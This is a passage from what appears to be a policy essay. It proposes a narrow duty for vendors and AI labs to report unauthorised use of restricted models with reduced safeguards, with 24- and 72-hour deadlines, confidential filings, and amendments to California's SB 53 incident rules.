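A narrow duty to report therefore seems worth having when someone without approval has used a restricted model with reduced safeguards, even if no harm is known. The vendor or customer would tell the lab within 24 hours of confirming this, and the lab would tell the government within 72 hours, name the vendor and say whether it had cut off the login. Both could correct their reports later, as SB 53 already allows. The reports should stay confidential, with a public count each year. A company that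 reports promptly should face a smaller penalty than one that hides an incident.

The 24-hour reporting duty on vendors matters most, because the American laws apply only to developers. A lab that wants this rule before it becomes law can write it into its vendor contracts. The duty on labs needs legislation. California could start by adding unauthorised use of a restricted model to its list of critical safety incidents, much as New York's legislators tried to do in 2025.
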